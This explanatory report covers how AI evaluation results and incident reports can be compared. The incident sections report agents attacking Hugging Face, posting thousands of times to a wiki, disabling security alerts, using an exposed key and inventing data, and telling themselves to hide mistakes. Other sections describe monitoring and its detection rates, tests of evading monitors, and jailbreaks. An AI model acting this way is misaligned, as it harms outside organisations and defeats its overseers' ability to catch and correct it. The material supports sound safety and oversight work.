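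The five newer models are the better guide because their horizons are closer to Sonnet 4.5's, but their ratios vary a lot. If they were a random sample of similar models, a 95% prediction interval for Sonnet 4.5 would run from about 95 to 235 minutes. A second estimate starts from the 164 minutes METR got when it ran Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software. For the three newest models in the earlier table, the new tasks then raised the result by a factor of 1.23 on average, which would put Sonnet 4.5 at about 200 minutes. An evaluator should label any such figure as an estimate and publish the interval with it. Running the test is much better if the model is still available.

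### When linking misleads

A single conversion factor works only if the ratio between new and old scores is about the same for weak and strong models. From METR's old task set to its new one, scores fell for both versions of GPT-4 and for GPT-4o, but rose for the five newer models listed. Fitting a sloping line to the logarithms of the scores would allow for this difference, but a line fitted to the seven listed models would put Opus 4.5 at about 440 minutes, whereas the new tasks gave 320.

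The new tasks also changed METR's estimate of how fast models are improving. The time horizon of the best models since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. The two trends used slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change to older models' results falling and newer models' results rising. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in what it is measuring in exchange for a better test.

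METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because the old and new series use the same results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR had no new results for these three models, so it added their old results to the new series without converting them.

Linking becomes much riskier when a new test covers a different ability. In a progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered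 none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Suppose an evaluator combined coding and judgement in one new score and linked it to an old score for coding alone. This year's best model scores 10 hours on the old test and 5 on the new one, a factor of 0.5. Next year's best model is four times better at coding but hardly better at judgement, and scores 40 hours on the old test and 10 on the new one, a factor of 0.25. Using last year's factor, the evaluator would have predicted 20 hours on the new test, twice the real result. The evaluator should keep the coding series separate and start a new one for judgement. Running a few models on both tests every year would also show whether the factor is changing.

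### Corrections to three public benchmarks

ARC Prize rescored ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games, within weeks of releasing it. In the March 2026 version of its paper, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. In the April revision, it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%. Anyone who had cited the March version to say that Google was ahead would have needed to correct the claim in April. Readers need each model's old and new scores to measure the effect of the rescoring, because these two figures belong to different models.

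The research organisation Epoch AI found more serious errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If every error had been a wrong answer in the answer key, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the original collection, but some errors were probably less serious, so the real limit may have been higher.

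The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't account for most of a change that large. When two models are only a few points apart, which one looks better could easily depend on the version used. Epoch's "v2" label is therefore useful, as long as people include it when they quote a score.

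SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a model has to write code that passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose ones that looked suspicious. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which can raise scores, while the faulty checks lower them.

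OpenAI decided that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Correcting its checks would have allowed evaluators to regrade stored solutions, but it wouldn't have removed the effects of training models on the problems. OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind.

| Change | How the organisation announced it | What happened to the old scores |
|---|---|---|
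| METR's new tasks and software, January 2026 | Detailed post with old and new results | METR reran 14 of 33 models and kept the old series available |
| METR's corrected calculation, March 2026 | One line in a list, then a full explanation 17 days later | METR recalculated them |
| ARC-AGI-3 rescoring, April 2026 | Revised version of the paper | New scores replaced them, with a different model in front |
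| FrontierMath corrections, June 2026 | New version of the problem set, labelled "v2" | The launch score still refers to the original 50 problems |
| SWE-bench Verified audit, February 2026 | Published audit | OpenAI withdrew its support for the test instead of correcting it |

METR's January announcement is the best example to follow for a change log because it shows both the reasons for the changes and their effect on individual models. METR explained a mistake better in its March correction, but someone who checked only the update list would have missed most of the explanation.

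Old scores also remain in other people's tables after an evaluator corrects or abandons a test. Evaluation Cards, the database by Reuel and colleagues, has a field for whether a model or benchmark is maintained, abandoned or superseded. The software can't fill in that field automatically, so it depends on developers volunteering the information.

### Changes between one model release and the next

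Developers also change how they run a test when the test itself stays the same. Anthropic, for example, has changed its setup for SWE-bench Verified several times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used 489 of the 500 problems and gave the model three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it used the full set, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, then turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs for Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7, it went back to five runs, with reasoning at its highest setting.

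Anthropic disclosed these settings, but a reader has to compare several long documents to find the changes, and a chart that puts the scores side by side can omit them entirely. A change log for each test, with one line per release, would solve this.

OpenAI was more consistent on the same benchmark. From o3-mini onwards, it used 477 of the problems, and where it described its method, it averaged four runs. But using fewer problems meant its scores were not directly comparable with Anthropic's. A model that solves 70% of the 477 problems could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23, and that range is wide enough to reverse a narrow lead. Google gave few details with Gemini 2.5, but it has published a separate document on its methods with later releases.

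Changes in what a score counts can matter more. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI asked o1 each question 64 times and used the most common answer, while for o3 it used the most common of eight answers. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the voting and added results in which the model could use software tools. OpenAI warned readers in a footnote not to compare results with and without tools. For many of its other results, it hasn't published the number of attempts or how it ran the test, so an outsider couldn't notice a change.

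### Fewer runs before a launch

A team may plan ten runs of a test, lose some to technical faults and have no time to repeat them before a launch. Reporting fewer runs is usually harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the results. Suppose a test has 500 problems, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one third of them and always gets the same result on the rest. Its score would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points from one run to the next. The average of 25 runs would vary by about 0.3 points, and the average of five by about 0.6.

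Choosing which runs to keep is a bigger problem. If staff complete ten runs and report only the best five, they raise the expected score by almost a full point. Readers can't tell from a published five-run average whether staff completed only five runs or picked the best five of ten. The log should give the number of runs planned, the number completed and the reason for leaving any out, which staff should record before they see the scores.

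### Edited system cards and rewritten policies

A developer can correct a system card after release by replacing the file at the same web address. If the developer in the invented laboratory test discovered the grader's errors a month after launch and changed 62% to 69% without noting the edit, people with different copies of the card would have different scores for the same model. Outsiders who had already relied on 62% would have no reason to check the card again. The developer should keep the earlier file available and list each edit with its date, separating changes to results or conclusions from corrections to spelling and layout.

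Changes to safety policies should be recorded in the same way, because these policies define which results count as dangerous and what the developer will do about them. In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

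A useful log of changes to a developer's policy would list every commitment added, changed or removed, with the old and new wording side by side. Readers can't identify the removed commitments from a version number and date alone. Some laws now require developers to publish changes to such policies, but a developer can meet that duty with a new document that is very hard to compare with the old one. A log would also help outside researchers update their assessments. For example, the score that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework in 2025 applies to an earlier version.

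The log should also name any model the developer was testing when it changed the policy. If a developer raises a danger threshold from 60% to 70% a week before releasing a model that scored 65%, the new policy permits a release that the old one might have blocked. The developer may have good evidence for the higher threshold, but it should publish that evidence and report the model's result against both thresholds.

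## How can incident reports from different developers be made comparable?

A change log lets readers follow one developer's method over time. Comparing incident counts from two developers is harder, because each developer decides where to look for incidents, what to count and what to tell the public.

### How the developer with fewer reports can have more incidents

The number of incidents a developer reports is roughly

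R = N × m × d × r

Here *N* is the true number of incidents and *m* is the share of activity that the developer monitors. The chance that a monitor notices an incident in that activity is *d*, and *r* is the share of noticed incidents that meet the developer's threshold for reporting. Take two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 200 | 50 |
| Share of activity monitored | 20% | 80% |
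| Chance that a monitor notices | 50% | 75% |
| Share that meets the reporting threshold | 30% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 6 | 18 |

Developer B reports three times as many incidents as Developer A, although A has four times as many as B. Dividing by the amount of activity doesn't correct this. If A ran 10 million sessions and B ran 5 million, A would report 0.6 incidents per million sessions and B would report 3.6, while the true rates would be 20 for A and 10 for B.

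If both developers published all three percentages, a reader could estimate each developer's total incidents from its number of reports. For A, 6 / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3) gives 200, and for B, 18 / (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6) gives 50. The estimate for A is rough because it depends on only six reports. If incidents occur independently, a count of six has a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 13.1, which gives a range of 73 to 435 for A's total. The same calculation for B gives 30 to 79. Both ranges leave out any error in the percentages, so the real uncertainty is larger.

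The calculation also assumes that the monitored sessions are typical. A developer with limited staff would sensibly monitor its riskiest sessions first. If the riskiest fifth contains 60% of all incidents, dividing the number of incidents found by 0.2 instead of 0.6 makes the estimate three times too high. The developer therefore has to publish how it chose the sessions as well as how many it monitored.

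### Estimating what the monitors miss

A developer can easily measure how much activity it monitors, but its chance of noticing an incident is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the incidents that the monitors missed.

One approach is to plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. If they catch 45 of 60, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 84%. The planted cases need to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because easier cases would make the rate too high. OpenAI could do something like this with the "auditor" agents described in its *How we measure alignment*. These AI systems search for ways to make another model misbehave, and staff can then check whether the company's safeguards would have detected the behaviour.

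Another approach estimates the total number of incidents by comparing two independent searches of the same sessions. Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 incidents and a manual review finds 30, with 12 in both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 30 that the reviewers found, or 40%, so the estimated total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two searches found 58 different incidents between them, which leaves about 42 that neither found. If both searches tend to catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher.

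### What an incident method has to state

| Field | What the developer should publish |
|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an incident, and whether the unit is an action, a session, an agent or an affected organisation |
| Severity scale | The levels, with an example of each |
| Detection route | Whether a monitor, an employee, a user, the victim or an outside researcher noticed first |
| Coverage | The share of activity monitored, how staff chose it, and the estimated detection rate |
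| Denominator | The number of sessions, decisions or hours of agent work, for each type of work |
| Near misses | What separates them from incidents, and whether the total includes them |
| Dates | When the event happened, when someone discovered it, and when the developer disclosed it |
| Investigator | Who investigated, and what records they could see |
| Corrections | Dated changes to earlier reports, including newly found victims |

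### What counts as an incident

In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI had known about the posts and chosen not to disclose them. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* gives the company's two reasons, that the activity was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour OpenAI had already reported. The case doesn't clearly fit the European code of practice either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's categories involve serious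 breaches or serious harm, and that its reports go to authorities, not the public.

Whether the wiki posts are an incident depends on the definition. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that applies its common framework for AI incidents to news reports and distinguishes incidents from hazards. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because users had lost data. By that reasoning, the wiki posts would probably not be an incident, because they caused no measurable harm, but they might be a hazard.

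The OECD monitor also has limits. An AI system wrote the explanation for the label on the GPT-5.6 entry, and that single entry covers many users' losses. A database built from news reports will also tend to contain more about companies that journalists follow closely, and it can't include events unknown outside the company. Such databases are useful for checking what developers disclose, but comparing companies' totals would partly measure press coverage.

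OpenAI's definition is much broader. The company treats "misalignment" as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a separate process for "critical safety incidents". To compare OpenAI's incident count with a competitor's, a reader needs to know which of the two processes produced it and whether the same event can appear in both.

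Even with a broad definition, some incidents are hard to classify. OpenAI has disclosed that an agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. One developer might record this as misalignment and another as an unclear instruction.

Developers can also disagree about the cause of an event. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that its models' intrusions into real organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and later retreated from that letter. OpenAI reported a case as misalignment even though a badly configured file system had contributed to it. If a form allows only one cause, similar events at the two companies could end up in different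 categories. A common form should let investigators list several causes, and should include the event in the count whatever the cause.

### How severe is an incident that does no harm?

A group of OpenAI's agents uploaded a workbook to a public website because a badly configured file system had kept them from sharing it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes this type of event as serious enough for OpenAI's monitoring to rate it "P0", the highest priority. The file came from a training task, so exposing it probably did little damage. The users who lost databases to GPT-5.6 suffered much more, although that agent had permission to work on their files.

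Two scores, one for the harm that occurred and one for how far the system exceeded its authorisation, would be more informative than a single severity scale, which would have to rank one of these events above the other. The workbook case would score low on harm and fairly high on exceeding authorisation. Developers could then agree to publish every event above a certain level on either score, so a company couldn't leave out a serious loss of control because nobody was hurt.

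An internal priority such as P0 is a poor substitute for these scores because it determines how quickly staff respond, and a company with a large response team can give more events the top priority.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki posts, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six earlier cases. The framework covers which cases the company will report, how it decides and what each report will include.

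At OpenAI, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Cases follow one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer and have no fixed deadline. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, would have gone on the track for complex cases, according to *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026).

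An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders, but the company still decides. Before the framework came out, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

Each OpenAI report is meant to include what happened, any harm, and how staff discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. For a single event, these fields cover much of the table above. They don't produce a count that readers can compare with another company's, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six cases as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

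This warning is especially important for OpenAI's reports because the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This rule is good for helping other developers learn. But if a type of misbehaviour goes from ten cases a month to a thousand without changing in kind, the number of reports could fall because it is no longer new. OpenAI could address this by regularly publishing a table of how often each known behaviour occurs.

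### Three dates for every incident

The discovery dates of the four cases below come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI disclosed them all on 16 September.

| Case | When it happened | Discovery | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model added unrelated instructions to its own working notes | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 38 |
| Models told themselves in such notes to hide mistakes | During GPT-5.6 Sol's training | 9 July | 69 |
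| A model used someone's exposed access key, then invented data | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | 114 |

The time from event to discovery roughly indicates how well a company monitors its agents, while the time from discovery to disclosure depends more on its willingness and ability to publish. For the access key, discovery took ten days and disclosure took almost four months. The uploaded file went undiscovered for about seven months. If a company published only the total delay, readers couldn't tell whether the company needed better monitoring or faster publication.

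OpenAI's new deadlines would shorten the second stage. Twelve business days from the discovery on 9 August would have ended on 25 August, about three weeks before the actual disclosure. A deadline would not shorten the first stage, and its effect depends on when the countdown starts, because staff could discover a problem in May and not formally classify it until July.

The choice of date also determines which period an incident is counted in. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, although one dates from October 2025. The description is accurate if "observed" means "discovered". A count by discovery date is final once the period ends, but it mixes old and new events. A count by event date is better for judging whether a newer model is safer, but the developer has to revise it as staff find older cases, just as US jobs figures are revised when employers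 reply late.

Suppose a developer has usually found 60% of a quarter's incidents by the time it publishes. If it has found 12 so far for the latest quarter, the eventual total will probably be around 20. Without this adjustment, the newest quarter looks safer than it was, especially for companies that discover incidents slowly.

### Comparing the summer's disclosures

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI had found more affected outside organisations and services than it first reported. OpenAI published its technical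 report on 26 August, the same day METR published a separate investigation.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported such incidents months after they happened.

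OpenAI looks much faster on these dates because Hugging Face made the attack on it public within days, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI took far longer to report incidents that no victim had announced, including the uploaded file. A fair comparison of reporting speed would therefore group incidents by how they were detected.

The companies and researchers also counted different things. Anthropic counted organisations, the wiki researchers counted posts, and OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries in the case of the unrelated instructions. These numbers can't be meaningfully added or ranked. A common rule could define one incident as all unauthorised activity from the same test or task and the same cause. Each incident report would then list the numbers of agents, actions and affected organisations separately. Under this rule, the wiki posts would probably be one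 incident with about 17,000 actions, and Anthropic's three breaches could be one incident or three, depending on whether they came from the same test.

The first report of an incident is also likely to be incomplete. If one developer publishes five days after discovering an incident and another publishes after 40, the faster one may seem to have had the smaller incident because it hadn't yet found all the victims. Comparisons should use reports written a similar time after discovery, for example each developer's account at 60 days.

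### What to divide by

OpenAI published comparable rates for one of its six cases. When a model works on a long task, it writes summaries so that it can continue after it runs out of room for earlier text. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. These percentages are more useful than a count such as 27 summaries, which could be out of a thousand or a hundred million.

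Astra's rate is about one-eighth of Sol's. Some of the difference could come from changes in the tasks, or from the monitors missing more of Astra's bad summaries. Fortune reports that Astra's written reasoning gives observers substantially less evidence of possible misbehaviour, which would matter if the monitors relied on that reasoning. To explain the whole difference, the monitors would have had to be about eight times less likely to notice a bad summary from Astra than one from Sol. That seems a lot, but planting bad summaries in both models' output and counting how many the monitors catch would settle it.

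Differences in the type of work can even reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose developer C has 1 incident per million chat sessions and 20 per million agent sessions, and developer D has 2 and 30. D is worse at both. If 10% of C's sessions involve agents but only 2% of D's do, the overall rates are

C: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.9

D: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.56

so D looks safer. Applying C's mix of sessions to both developers gives 2.9 for C and 4.8 for D. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Readers can do it themselves if developers publish separate rates for each type of work and use the same types.

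OpenAI acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons even between its own models. It partly avoids this problem by having different models continue the same set of real conversations, with identifying details removed. Different developers could also run their models on a shared set, though privacy rules would probably limit it to conversations whose users had agreed to this use. The results would only show how models behave in those conversations, and rare incidents might never appear.

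### What Anthropic's oversight figures measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's oversight system blocked about one in 47,000 of over a billion decisions by internal agents in a month. About 50 transcripts a week went to people for review. According to Engadget, the company's proposed measure also includes how much agent activity it monitors and how long reviews take.

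At that rate, a billion decisions means about 21,000 blocks a month, or 700 a day. Measuring blocks against hours of agent work gives a different impression. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *אנתרופיק מציגה* that about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform. If that number was steady and the decisions came from the same platform, the system blocked roughly one decision for every 1,000 hours of agent work.

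Neither version is an incident rate. A blocked decision is at most a near miss, because the system stopped it, and it may have been harmless. The figure also excludes anything the system failed to notice. Two very different situations could produce the same published rate:

| Per billion decisions | Cautious system, few bad decisions | Weak system, many bad decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised decisions | 1,000 | 40,000 |
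| Unauthorised decisions blocked | 900 | 20,000 |
| Unauthorised decisions missed | 100 | 20,000 |
| Harmless decisions blocked | 20,400 | 1,300 |
| Total blocked | 21,300, or one in 47,000 | 21,300, or one in 47,000 |

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's real figures could lie anywhere between the two columns or outside them. Manually checking 200 randomly chosen blocks would narrow the possibilities, because about 8 of them would be truly unauthorised with the cautious system and about 188 with the weak one. Planted tests are more practical than randomly sampling the decisions the system let through, because even with the weak system only one in 50,000 of those is unauthorised, and reviewers would have to read about 150,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

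The number of transcripts that people review depends on staffing as well as on the agents' behaviour. Fifty reviews a week could cover every case that looked serious, or only as many as the team had time to read. Anthropic could show which by publishing its rule for escalating transcripts and the number waiting for review.

Readers might also confuse monitoring coverage with the share of computing power used for safety. Scripps News reports that Anthropic dedicates 6% to 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring. Globes reports more specifically that, in one week of July, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-led work. Safety work includes much more than monitoring, and neither percentage is the share of agents that Anthropic monitors.

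Even so, Anthropic's figures have a large and clearly stated denominator, which OpenAI's six reports lack. OpenAI's reports describe individual events in detail. A developer that published both kinds of information would let readers see how often its systems intervened and what the failures looked like.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Some differences between incident reports come from their different purposes. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse:

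- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, so that they can learn about risks and prevent harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It usually goes in one direction and is often compulsory.
- Incident response is the urgent work of containing an event and repairing the damage, mainly by the developer's own staff.

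After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the response would include stopping the agents and helping the victim. The developer might then have to report the attack to a regulator, and it could warn competitors about the weakness so they could check their own systems. The warning needs technical detail but not a count of incidents, while the regulator needs consistent categories. OpenAI's public misalignment reports don't quite match the response, the regulatory report or the warning, because they go to everyone and OpenAI chooses the cases.

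The Forum wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm. Companies will interpret vague criteria differently, so their reports won't be comparable. If the criteria are too broad, too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. The Forum also warns against setting deadlines on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address this concern, and OpenAI's framework allows for that.

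Under the Forum's approach, companies would mostly report near misses through voluntary channels, because compulsory reporting of every worrying signal could discourage them from sharing. This argument is reasonable, though the Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have an interest in keeping compulsory reporting narrow. But voluntary sharing gives a poor basis for comparison, because a company that shares 40 near misses may have had more of them than one that shares five, or may just be more open. The voluntary channel would need to collect the same coverage figures as the compulsory one.

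### Does openness punish the developer that looks hardest?

In the invented example, developer B monitors four times as much of its activity as A and has a lower reporting threshold, so it has three times as many reports. A customer or legislator who sees only the totals will prefer A. B could therefore improve its reputation by monitoring less, which is a bad incentive.

Some evidence suggests that this risk is real. OpenAI warned that its six cases did not measure frequency, but ITPro still used the phrase "six more rogue AI incidents" in its headline. A competitor that had published nothing would have avoided such headlines.

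Silence can be expensive too. OpenAI faced renewed criticism when outsiders revealed the wiki posts it had decided not to disclose. Suppose voluntary disclosure costs a company *c* in lost reputation, exposure by someone else costs *C*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. A company that cares only about reputation will disclose if

c < qC

If being exposed hurts a company's reputation five times as much as disclosing an incident, a company concerned only with its reputation will disclose whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance will often be that high for an attack on another company. It is probably lower for strange instructions in a model's private notes, because nobody outside the developer can see them. Developers concerned only with reputation therefore have the least reason to disclose internal events, which may be the earliest signs of trouble.

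Confidential reporting would let a developer give a trusted body its full records, including near misses, with much less risk to its reputation. The Forum's brief mentions aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have had to solve similar problems, though it doesn't describe their systems. The public couldn't compare companies unless the trusted body published something, and the body would need enough staff to notice patterns in the reports.

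A body that collects the reports could publish pooled figures, such as the estimated incidents per million agent sessions across all developers. These would show whether the industry's record was improving without identifying any developer. But with so few large developers, pooling might not conceal much. If three companies have 30 incidents between them and two announce totals of 18 and 6, anyone can work out that the third had 6. Pooling would also hide a company that was much worse than the others, so it suits near misses and minor events better than serious ones.

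Regulators could protect near-miss reports most directly by promising not to use a prompt and honest report to penalise the developer. The Forum makes the related point that taking part in voluntary sharing shouldn't by itself trigger a duty to report. Protecting near-miss reports gives companies a reason to label more events as near misses, so the boundary between near misses and incidents has to depend on facts that an outsider can check. For example, any unauthorised access to another organisation's system could count as an incident even if the agent took nothing. The protection should end if the developer conceals or alters its records.

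Developers could publish their coverage figures under any of these arrangements. If B published its 18 reports with its 80% coverage and 75% detection rate, and A published its 6 reports with its 20% coverage and 50% detection rate, readers could see that A had missed far more incidents. Insurers and large customers could then ask for a minimum level of monitoring before they looked at incident counts. A developer that refused to publish its coverage would get no credit for a low count.

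## How do developers share methods with one another?

Besides publishing reports, some developers exchange information about their testing methods under a confidential agreement or release their testing software. In 2025, two developers ran their own tests on each other's models. Government institutes also run joint tests, which provide some of the best evidence of what goes wrong when several teams try to use the same method.

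### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

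- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which plants harmful material in its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Companies can share who might be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

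The categories do not include evaluation procedures. A company might send its procedure along with a warning about a dangerous capability, but nothing in the public description requires this. Without the procedure, a competitor whose model scores lower can't tell whether to be reassured.

The Forum addressed procedures separately in March 2025, when it outlined which details of biological tests its members thought companies should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private.

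The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose.

The only evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum, which its industry members support. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result. The Forum could publish yearly counts of the items shared in each category, and of those that led a recipient to change something, without revealing their contents.

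Outsiders can see more evidence that developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, which received money from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that the Forum now manages. The test's 322 questions are available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used versions of it, but the differences between their reports show that they lacked a common method even with access to the same questions.

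### Methods shared as code

Companies outside the Forum can also use published code. UK AISI's Inspect provides standard ways to represent the parts of a test, such as a model's messages and its use of tools. METR has used it, as have several governments in joint tests. The cybersecurity tests described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also used code that the US institute, CAISI, had published for running a set of hacking tasks.

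Anthropic has released several of its own tests. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a second model detecting the harmful one. Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another in invented situations and a third model grades the results.

Two developers can use the same tool and still get results that aren't comparable. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an earlier auditing agent of this kind with 250 starting instructions. They warn that the scores depended heavily on this "fairly arbitrary" set, so the absolute values meant little. A developer that reports a score from a shared tool should therefore also publish the tool's version, the starting instructions and the grading model.

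### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. They showed each other the results before publishing separate reports on 27 August.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
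| Main subjects | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false answers and scheming |
| Claude's extended reasoning | Off in the main automated test | On in most cases |

Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini, and refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for false answers.

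The two reports used the same model name for different reasoning settings. In OpenAI's scheming tests, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. A reader who combined the two reports would therefore be mixing results from two test conditions.

The software caused a bigger problem because Anthropic had built its main test harness for Claude. The harness made OpenAI's models write their tool requests as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. The harness also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, a practice that later lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 as well.

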